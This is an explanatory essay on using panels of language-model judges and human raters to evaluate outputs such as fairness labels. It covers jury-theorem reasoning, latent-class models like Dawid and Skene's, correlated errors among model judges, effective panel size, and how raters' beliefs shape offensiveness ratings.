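If raters are better than chance and their errors are independent, their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. Suppose two raters choose between two labels and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Both are right on 64 per cent of the replies and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so a label they agree on is correct 94 per cent of the time. If three raters all agree, their label is correct 98.5 per cent of the time. Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are many labels, because raters who err independently rarely pick the same wrong one. With ten labels and equally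 likely wrong answers, two raters who agree are right 99.3 per cent of the time.

The best-known result of this kind is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as the logic behind panels of model judges. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and all vote independently, the accuracy of the majority rises with the size of the panel and approaches 100 per cent. When each voter is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time on a panel of three, 90 per cent on a panel of nine and about 98 per cent on a panel of 25. When each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, larger panels are less accurate, and the majority on a panel of nine is right 27 per cent of the time.

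The theorem's conclusion can fail even when each judge's average accuracy is above one half. Suppose nine judges score a set of replies, half containing open slurs and half containing coded stereotypes. Each judge is always right about the slurs but only 40 per cent accurate on the stereotypes, which makes 70 per cent overall. If they vote independently on each reply, the majority is right on every slur but on only 27 per cent of the stereotypes, or 63 per cent overall, which is worse than a single judge. Adding more judges lowers this figure towards 50 per cent. The judges' errors cluster on the coded stereotypes, so their correctness is correlated over the whole set despite the independent votes.

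Shared errors also weaken unanimity as evidence that raters are right. When Kohli's nine model judges all gave the same label on a language-understanding task, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

Averaging numerical scores has the same limit, as it does for self-reported heights on dating websites. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, but it reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would.

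### How latent-class models estimate accuracy

Statisticians have tried to learn more from agreement by analyzing the whole pattern of ratings. A *latent-class model* treats the correct label of each item as a hidden variable and estimates each rater's accuracy from the ratings alone. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the version that researchers now use most for human annotators and model judges.

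The model has one unknown for prevalence, the share of replies that are truly unfair, and two for each rater: sensitivity, the share of unfair replies the rater flags, and specificity, the share of fair replies the rater passes. It also assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among replies with the same correct label, one rater's label says nothing about another's. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, write out the resulting formula. With π for prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the probability that three raters all flag a reply is

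π·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·(1 − Sp₃)

The first term covers replies that are unfair and the second covers those that are fair. Each of the other seven patterns of labels has a similar formula. The researcher then looks for the values that best reproduce the observed counts. Dawid and Skene's procedure does this in four steps:

1. Guess the label of each reply, for example by majority vote.
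2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each reply is unfair, giving more weight to the more accurate raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a rater's weight as the logarithm of Se·Sp / ((1 − Se)(1 − Sp)), where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. A rater with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity gets a weight of 4.4, one with 60 per cent gets 0.8, and one who guesses gets 0.

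It may seem odd that ratings alone can show who is accurate. A simple case explains it. Suppose half of the replies are unfair and each rater is equally accurate on fair and unfair ones. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Define a pair's net agreement as the share of replies on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If errors are independent, a pair's net agreement is the product of the two edges. For raters A, B and C it follows that

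(edge of A)² = net agreement AB × net agreement AC / net agreement BC

Suppose A and B agree on 82 per cent of the replies, and each agrees with C on 66 per cent. The net agreements are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.32. A's edge is therefore √0.64, or 0.8, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. The same calculation gives accuracies of 90 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C, which identifies C as the weakest rater without knowing any of the correct labels.

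Estimating raters' accuracy from their agreement alone takes at least three raters when there is only one population. The shares of the eight possible rating patterns add up to 1, so they give seven independent numbers. That is just enough for the model's seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved that problem by using two populations with different prevalence and assuming that each rater's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, which gives six numbers for six unknowns.

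*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application of their method to 411 trials from the older jury study, with burglary and car theft as the two populations. Juries acquitted an estimated 19 per cent of the guilty and convicted an estimated 1 per cent of the innocent. The estimate that judges would convict none of the innocent had a standard error of 40 percentage points, so it was nearly uninformative.

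An evaluator with two model judges could treat replies from two chatbots as the two populations. But the method would then assume that the judges are equally accurate on both chatbots, which is one of the things the evaluator has to establish for a fair comparison.

### Three judges and a shared rule

These models depend on conditional independence. Suppose three judges label 1,000 replies, half of which are unfair, and each pair agrees on 82 per cent of the replies. Each pair's net agreement is then 0.64, which gives an estimated accuracy of 90 per cent for each judge.

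Now suppose that the judges all lean on a crude rule, such as flagging any reply that mentions a group alongside a negative word. The rule flags some harmless replies and misses stereotypes phrased as compliments, and it is right on 70 per cent of the unfair replies and 70 per cent of the fair ones. Each judge follows the rule 90 per cent of the time and departs from it at random otherwise. A judge is right either by following the rule when it is right (0.9 × 0.7) or by departing from it when it is wrong (0.1 × 0.3), which makes an accuracy of 66 per cent. The expected counts are the same in both cases:

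| | Independent errors | Shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| All three say "unfair" | 365 | 365 |
| All three say "fair" | 365 | 365 |
| Each of the six split patterns | 45 | 45 |
| Accuracy of each judge | 90% | 66% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 97% | 69% |
| Accuracy when all three agree | 99.9% | 70% |

No statistical test on these ratings could distinguish the two columns, because the first three rows contain all the information in the ratings. A larger sample wouldn't help either. With more judges, the majority would follow the rule more closely, so the majority's accuracy would approach 70 per cent. If the rule were right on half of the replies, the judges would do no better than chance, and the table of ratings would still be the same.

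The model's accuracy estimate is in effect a measure of how well the judges follow the rule. In terms of the first formula, the correlation between the judges' correctness is about 0.6, but the model assumes it is 0. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) shows how to correct the three-rater formula for a dependent pair by subtracting the pair's excess net agreement before dividing. Here the excess is about 0.54 for every pair, and subtracting it from all three does give 66 per cent, but calculating the excess requires knowing how often the judges are right.

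Something similar happened in a survey that Spencer describes. Researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade, and compared the answers with the university's records. A latent-class model estimated that 2.1 per cent of graduates with such a grade denied it on the first question, but the records showed that 26.2 per cent did. Presumably, graduates who had forgotten or hidden a bad grade denied it under more than one wording, and the model treated their consistent answers as correct.

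In another of his examples, 666 people took three hearing tests. The model estimated that the first test gave a false alarm for 12.9 per cent of people with normal hearing, but comparison with a definitive test put the rate at 40.1 per cent. Building on earlier work by John Uebersax, Spencer shows that under fairly common conditions the hidden class that the model constructs makes the raters look at least as accurate as they are.

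### What diagnostic testing learned about dependent errors

Medical statisticians have faced this problem for decades, because two blood tests that detect the same substance tend to fail on the same patients. In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derived explicit formulas for the three-test estimates and concluded that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when the tests are not conditionally independent. They argue that researchers have to justify their assumptions about dependence from a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

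The obvious remedy is to include the dependence in the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* describes the two usual ways to do this, which are to add a term for each pair of tests that may err together, or to add a hidden trait of the patient, such as the severity of the disease, that affects several tests at once. Both add unknowns, and Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that the data may then contain too little information for a unique estimate. Three raters supply just enough numbers to estimate the model without these additions. Four raters supply 15 numbers, but a model with a term for every pair, among both the unfair and the fair replies, has 21 unknowns.

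The ratings are also not a reliable guide to which form of dependence is correct. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong form biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. They also found that with only a few tests, the usual statistical comparisons may not distinguish a correct model from a wrong one.

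Okkaoglu and colleagues examined the standard checks by simulating data for four tests under 504 combinations of settings. Only the first two tests had dependent errors. The checks identified that pair 10 to 12 per cent of the time, but pointed to the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 50 to 65 per cent of the time. This is probably because the model treats what the dependent pair share as the disease itself, which leaves the agreement between the other two unexplained. The model also tended to overestimate the dependent tests' sensitivity, typically by about nine percentage points.

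The simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* suggest that a latent-class model that wrongly assumes independence is still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. By the same reasoning, a latent-class estimate may be better than using a single judge as the answer key, provided nobody takes its accuracy figures at face value.

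### Newer models for panels of judges

Several recent methods adapt this work to language models. Balasubramanian and colleagues allow each pair of judges its own tendency to agree or disagree. In their example, the first and third of three judges share much of their training and usually agree. On one item, the first judge votes no and the other two vote yes. A method that assumes the judges are independent gives "yes" a probability of 97 per cent, even with each judge's exact error rates. The correct probability is 4 per cent, because this split is far rarer when the answer is yes than when it is no.

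Adding more judges does not necessarily fix a method that assumes they judge independently, even if each judge is better than chance. On some items the whole panel can choose the same wrong answer, and the method still counts each vote as independent evidence.

When six real judges labelled online comments as toxic or not, the best model was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a weighted majority vote that assumed the judges were independent. These figures measure agreement with a human majority, because a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had said so. The method needs no labels, but it needs many items (up to 3,000 comments in this test) and dependence between judges that can be detected from their votes. The shared rule creates dependence that can't be detected this way, because its table fits the independent model perfectly.

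*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that several hidden factors influence the judges' scores. One is true quality, and the others are confounders such as length or style. The method separates the factors statistically, but it needs a further assumption to decide which one is quality, because the scores alone don't identify it. By default, it picks the factor that accounts for the most shared variation among the judges. If a shared mistake accounts for more of that variation than the judges' shared perception of quality, the method will pick the mistake. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings instead, or preferring factors that influence all the judges about equally. The second option wouldn't help against a mistaken rule that every judge follows.

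CARE had the lowest error on all six data sets with numerical scores, with up to 26.8 per cent less error than majority vote. One of its two versions also had the best accuracy on five of the six data sets with labels or preferences. On a set of toxic comments, one version reached 78 per cent accuracy, against 69 per cent for majority vote and 74 per cent for Dawid and Skene's method. But on a data set of human preferences, that version scored only 54 per cent, against 63 per cent for majority vote and 70 per cent for CARE's other version. An evaluator without labels might therefore not know which version to trust.

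*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states that judges' scores and disagreements cannot identify an error common to all the judges without further assumptions or an external anchor, which is a reference measurement from outside the panel. If two judges share both a perception of quality and a bias, the covariance of their scores is the variance of quality plus the variance of the bias. If the anchor is free of that bias, its covariance with a judge's scores contains only the variance of quality, so subtracting it from the first covariance gives the variance of the bias. For example, if the covariances are 1.8 and 1.0, the shared bias has a variance of 0.8.

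The subtraction fails if the people who made the anchor share the judges' bias. In *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, Sunkavalli (2026) gives a method for estimating how far an anchor shares that bias, using at least two judges and two anchors. Sunkavalli assumes that a single common factor explains all the shared error. The method would still count a bias that affects every judge and anchor equally as quality, without any warning. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of people and one of models from six providers, and both failed the preliminary check of whether the method applied.

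A small number of known answers can help more than a better model of the ratings. In a follow-up to their 2004 paper, which the National Institutes of Health summarise, Albert and Dodd found that definitive results for even a small percentage of cases made the error estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

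## Do model judges make the same mistakes?

Model judges often make the same mistakes on tasks where researchers can check their answers. Researchers need a known answer to identify a mistake, so most studies of shared mistakes use exam questions or other items with an answer key, and few concern fairness.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, 71 models had answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard,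 where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two human test-takers would also match more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, so better models may choose them more often.

That may help explain their most worrying result, that more accurate models share more errors. On Helm, when two models of average accuracy were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The regression predicts 74 per cent if both models are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same developer added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, accuracy had the smaller effect. Having the same developer added 7 points and having the same base architecture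 added 8, while higher accuracy in both models added 5.

Company names are a poor guide to whether models make independent mistakes. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong, whereas CAPA uses every question. It has the same form as kappa, (O − E) / (1 − E), but E is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 49 per cent and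 both would pick the same wrong option on 3 per cent, so E is 0.52. If they agree on 76 per cent, CAPA is 0.24 / 0.48, or 0.5.

CAPA also uses the probability that a model gives each option. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two options and the other 49 to 51, their top answers differ, but CAPA counts them as agreeing half the time. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

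### Judges and the models they resemble

Shared mistakes change the scores that a judge gives. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The model under test gains a point wherever it shares the judge's wrong answer and loses one wherever it is right and the judge is wrong:

inflation = share with the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right

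Suppose a judge grades a model by whether their answers match, and that on four-option questions the judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the model 60 per cent. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts a wrong answer on about 3 per cent of questions and rejects a right one on about 12 per cent, so the model scores about 9 points too low. Now suppose the model also fails on three quarters of the questions the judge gets wrong, and picks the judge's option in 60 per cent of those failures. The judge then accepts a wrong answer on 9 per cent of questions and rejects a right one on 5 per cent, so the model scores 4 points too high.

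On Helm, judges tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge cannot identify a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong.

In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 51. Across all the models, a judge's marks correlated at 0.84 on average with CAPA, a measure of how similar the judge and the model are. Part of that reflects accuracy, since good models resemble good judges, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still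 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Evaluators therefore can't remove this bias just by not letting a model judge itself, because judges also favour other models that resemble them.

### The effective number of raters

Kohli measured how much the errors of nine model judges overlap. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did textual inference, which on the main dataset means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label served as the correct answer. On the main dataset, the average correlation in errors between pairs of judges was 0.391.

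The *effective number of raters* is the number of independent raters whose average would be as steady as that of the real panel. If each rater's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at c, the average of k raters has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)c) / k. The average of n independent raters has a variance of 1/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

On the main dataset, nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent judges. The figures for the other two datasets are 2.35 and 2.48. As the panel grows, the main dataset's figure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.6. Five judges already reach 1.96. The audit of cultural advice used two judges from different companies. If their errors overlapped as much as those of Kohli's cross-company pairs (0.389), the two were equivalent to 1.4 independent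 raters.

Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would reach about 94 per cent accuracy by majority vote. The real panel reached 72.0 per cent, and its best member reached 71.8. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them.

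More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's accuracy from the votes, scored 70.7 per cent, below the simple majority. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on items with known answers gave 72.2 per cent. Across four datasets, these two methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. A third method, which used the correlations to set the weights, closed 21 per cent of the gap on one dataset but did worse than the simple majority on another. Changing the prompt or the temperature barely changed the overlap. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

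Errors in the answer key seem to explain little of this overlap. They could produce some of it, because when a majority label is wrong, every judge that gave the right answer is counted as wrong. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the human raters agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies and the key doesn't come from a vote.

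Two other panels from 2026 gave similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, each with three different prompts, check whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute such as colour. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) had 13 open models score the quality of chatbot replies. The judges' raw scores correlated at 0.49 to 0.71, but raw scores also correlate when judges are both right. The paper's second measure, which records whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference scores, is more comparable to Kohli's figure.

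| Panel | Judges | Correlation | Effective number | Limit (1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, textual inference | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | 2.6–3.0 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product attributes | 21 (7 models × 3 prompts) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Acharya and colleagues, reply quality | 13 | 0.45–0.53 | 1.8–2.0 | 1.9–2.2 |

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. Scarinci and colleagues' panel was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for its best single judge. An expert who checked 100 of the panel's unanimous labels overturned none, though the error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The sample also included only labels on which the panel agreed with the program that had generated the data, so mistakes were less likely there. The results support using different models rather than different prompts. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts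 for the same model and at 0.34 between models, and three models with one prompt each were more accurate than one model with three prompts (91.8 against 89.9 per cent).

None of these panels rated fairness. *UDHRBench* (2026) comes closer, testing whether judges recognise human rights violations in chatbot replies. It found that judges can err in opposite directions. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, in Fanar's case by up to twenty to one, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Opposite leanings reduce the overlap in their errors, but three judges that lean the same way can still outvote the fourth, and the error counts don't show whether those three missed the same violations.

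### Three agreements side by side

Where a criterion has no answer key, researchers can still check whether judges agree with people as much as they agree with one another. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on two benchmarks in Indian languages. They tested 42 judges, including 15 ordinary language models and 27 variants they had trained further, recalibrated or shown examples.

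In their main comparison, Mukherjee and colleagues had five of the ordinary models, including GPT-4, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, score 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight languages. Three people had rated each answer. One of the three rubrics, task quality, measured whether an answer met requirements that a reader can verify. The researchers treat the other two as subjective. The table gives the average correlation for each kind of pair.

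| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Hallucinations (invented content) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |

The third column shows that, on the subjective rubrics, the model judges' agreement with one another comes partly from something other than what the rubrics are meant to measure. The first two columns alone would suggest that the judges were as good as people.

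A standard correction from test theory estimates the correlation between what the judges have in common and what the people have in common. It divides the judge–person correlation by the square root of the product of the judge–judge and person–person correlations, which removes each rater's individual noise. If both groups applied the same standard, the result would be about 1. It is 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability, so the judges' shared standard overlaps with the people's but clearly differs from it.

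This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. It is often possible to check whether an answer contains an invented fact, so on the hallucination rubric the judges may sometimes have been right and the people wrong. The contrast between verifiable rubrics and the others is also based on only one verifiable rubric. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied a great deal by language, and was 0.23 in Bengali but almost zero in Telugu.

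Mukherjee and colleagues describe these results as angles, which for a single rubric are another way to write correlations. Each rater is represented by an arrow with one dimension for each answer, whose coordinates are the rater's scores minus their average score. Two raters' arrows point the same way if their scores rise and fall in exact proportion, and are at 90° if their scores are unrelated. The cosine of the angle is the correlation, so 60° means a correlation of 0.5. The more widely a rater's scores are spread, the longer the arrow.

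Comparing a judge with an average gives the judge an advantage, so the researchers held out one person at a time and measured both that person and the judges against the mean of the other two people. On task quality, the judges averaged 60.7° and the held-out person 56.4°. The gap was wider on linguistic acceptability (75.4° and 64.4°) and hallucinations (73.1° and 63.8°).

Averaging several judges' scores (*ensembling*) narrowed the gap. With all five judges, the angle fell to 51.2° on task quality, smaller than the held-out person's, but only to 67.6° and 65.5° on the other two rubrics. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of such judges would match the held-out person on those two, but they assume that each added judge brings a fixed fraction of the previous one's improvement. The usual formula for averages instead gives a limit of about 65° for linguistic acceptability, nearly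 level with the person, and about 60° for hallucinations, better than the person.

One person is a low standard, though, because two people correlate at only 0.36. By the same formula, a very large panel of people would reach about 43° on both rubrics. Adding model judges does not change the standard they share, so the conclusion that ensembling cannot replace people holds even if the extrapolation is wrong.

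Training changed the spread of the models' scores more than their agreement with human scores. The researchers trained three open models on human ratings of answers to health questions. Before training, the models' scores had about a third of the spread of the human scores, and afterwards they had slightly more spread than the human scores. The angle between the model and human scores stayed at 87° to 88°, calculated over four rubrics at once by a stricter method than the figures above. The trained models used the ends of the scale as much as people did, but mostly for different answers. The best result came from a trained model that also saw human-rated examples each time it scored an answer, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.18 with the human scores.

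The health data is weak evidence about training in general. It combines ratings from 15 annotators without recording who gave each one, so nobody can tell how well the annotators agreed. If they hardly agreed, training could not have brought a judge much closer to them.

### Why judges err alike

Model judges may make the same mistakes because they share training data, tuning methods, ways of reading a rubric or a preference for familiar text. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, adds shared prompts as another possible cause. The evidence rules out some simple explanations but doesn't isolate a cause.

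Judges from different companies also make similar mistakes, so a shared company doesn't fully explain the overlap. Kohli found an average error correlation of about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different ones. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

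There is better evidence that tuning makes models err alike. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually tunes it on examples of instructions and good replies. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon3 model with a Llama and a Mistral model of similar size and accuracy. After tuning, CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for the Llama comparison and from 0.02 to 0.16 for the Mistral one. Similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among tuned models. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may use similar tuning data. They also tested Mamba, which has a different architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models err differently. All of these comparisons use existing models, and the researchers say that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar to others without making it worse.

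Judges can also share tuning directly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One, Perplexity's Decider, was trained partly on examples labelled by a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the judges in the study. The developer of the other, Jev, does not disclose its training data.

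Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and the Decider with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On all seven sets with graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels, although the researchers had expected such different designs to fail in different places. On the 84 graded items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the three language models repeated its answer in 96.0 per cent of their verdicts. The expected rate was 50.3 per cent, based on how often they gave that wrong answer to similar items. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent.

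Many of these "errors" are open to dispute. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they had disagreed on 62 of those. Some of the repeated answers may have been reasonable minority views.

In the same study, people put 36 per cent of their ratings for a set of essays by learners of English in the top two levels, but neither Jev nor any of the three language models put more than about 4 per cent there. The human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as how much to forgive in a learner's essay. If so, every judge that takes the criteria literally would be too harsh. Jev's developer warns that Jev may read instructions literally. But the Decider, given the same criteria, matched the human labels about as often as individual raters did, so the wording alone didn't force a harsh reading.

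Rao and Callison-Burch list five possible causes: literal reading, unstated conventions, shared training, reluctance to give top marks, and human disagreement. They say their data cannot distinguish between these causes, and propose giving the same criteria to untrained people. If these readers were as harsh as the models, the criteria would be at fault; otherwise, the models' training would be a likelier cause.

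A preference for familiar text is the hardest explanation to assess, because a judge can favour a similar model for reasons other than style. In the exam data of Kim and colleagues, the judge saw no prose but still inflated the scores of related models, because they gave the same wrong answers as it did. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, shared errors and a preference for familiar style could both have contributed. Mukherjee and colleagues tested for favouritism on the health answers, where two of the three models that wrote them came from the same families as some judges. Those judges rated their own family's answers no differently than the other judges did. This is evidence against family favouritism in that data, but all the judges could still share a preference for the style of language models in general.

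### People share errors too

People's errors are also correlated, but much less than the models' errors on this task. Kohli estimated an effective number of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for panels of ten human raters on the three inference datasets, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models. By the formula above, these figures imply error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

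The comparison probably makes people look better than they are. Kohli had no record of which person gave which label, and simulated each panel by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred given to each item. In this simulation, two people's errors correlate only because some items are harder than others. If some annotators shared a habit, such as reading "some" as "not all", the simulation would miss the correlation it caused between their answers. The answer key also came from the same hundred people, so a mistake that most of them made counts as the correct answer.

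Model judges can also share people's mistakes. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, simulates this problem. A model that was meant to pass did so every time when it shared the simulated people's bias, just as it did when there was no bias. When only the people were biased, it passed about 90 per cent of the time, because it disagreed with them wherever it avoided their mistake.

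## Whose judgement does agreement with people record?

Agreement with people records the judgement of the people who did the rating. An evaluator who reports that a model judge matches "human ratings" has compared it with a *reference panel*, often a handful of students, crowdworkers or colleagues. Another panel might have given a different result. Panel members who share a background may also share blind spots, which make them agree more without making their labels more accurate.

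### How a uniform panel raises agreement

Suppose 100 replies mention a religious minority. Sixty are harmless, 20 contain open insults, and 20 contain a coded insult that only members of the minority recognise. Two outsiders flag only the open insults. They agree on every reply, so Fleiss's kappa is 1, but they have mislabelled the 20 coded insults. Three members of the minority then join the panel and flag all 40 insults. The panel splits three to two on the coded insults, so kappa falls to 0.72, but the majority label is now right on all 100 replies instead of 80.

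The improvement depends on how the evaluator combines the labels. If just two members of the minority had joined a panel of three outsiders, kappa would have fallen to 0.70 and a majority vote would still have missed every coded insult. The evaluator could at least have used the split votes to find replies to look at again.

Careless raters lower kappa too, so a fall in agreement does not prove that a panel has improved. The new raters in the example help because they know what the code means, but an evaluator who treats disagreement as a fault may remove them. Narayanan notes that HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public collections of human ratings, include only the ratings of the three annotators who agreed most, out of up to five per item. This rule discards some careless ratings, along with those of any careful rater who noticed something the others missed. It also makes the published ratings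 look more reliable than the full set.

### Who finds a text offensive

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how far ratings of online posts depend on who gives them. They recruited 641 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 85 per cent were white and 13 per cent Black; 59 per cent were liberal and 29 per cent conservative. Everyone rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

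The table shows the results for the anti-Black posts. Most figures are correlations. For gender and race, the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. The last column, calculated from the offensiveness figures, gives the share of the variation between raters that each characteristic accounts for. These shares overlap because the characteristics are correlated with each other.

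| Rater characteristic | Rated offensive | Rated racist | Share of variation (offensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | r = −0.57 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | r = 0.45 | r = 0.53 | 20% |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free | r = −0.39 | r = −0.47 | 16% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | r = −0.44 | 14% |
| Gender (women rated higher) | d = 0.32 | d = 0.34 | 3% |
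| Race (Black participants rated higher) | d = 0.30 | not significant | 1% |

Beliefs mattered far more than race or gender. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Given that difference, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant only about 58 per cent of the time. An evaluator who recruits raters by race alone could therefore end up with a racially diverse panel whose members hold much the same views.

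There are two reasons for some caution about the figures for beliefs. First, the questionnaire on racist beliefs partly measures whether a person denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the five posts claims that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". People who agree with that post are unlikely to call it racist, so the questionnaire and the rating partly measure the same thing. Second, each correlation uses a participant's average rating over several posts, which evens out chance variation, so the same beliefs would predict any single rating less well.

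In a second study, 173 participants rated 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Participants with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist, but Sap and colleagues report no significant association between ratings of these posts and the raters' race or political leaning.

Conservative participants gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings and posts in African American English higher ones, so a mostly conservative panel would change which texts count as toxic as well as how many. Sap and colleagues found a similar slant in PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector, whose scores on anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of participants with more racist beliefs. An evaluator who validated the detector against those participants would have found better agreement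 than one who used the others.

Participants in both studies gave their own impressions, without a definition of offensiveness to apply. A detailed rubric might narrow the differences between raters, so the effects may be smaller in evaluations with strict instructions.

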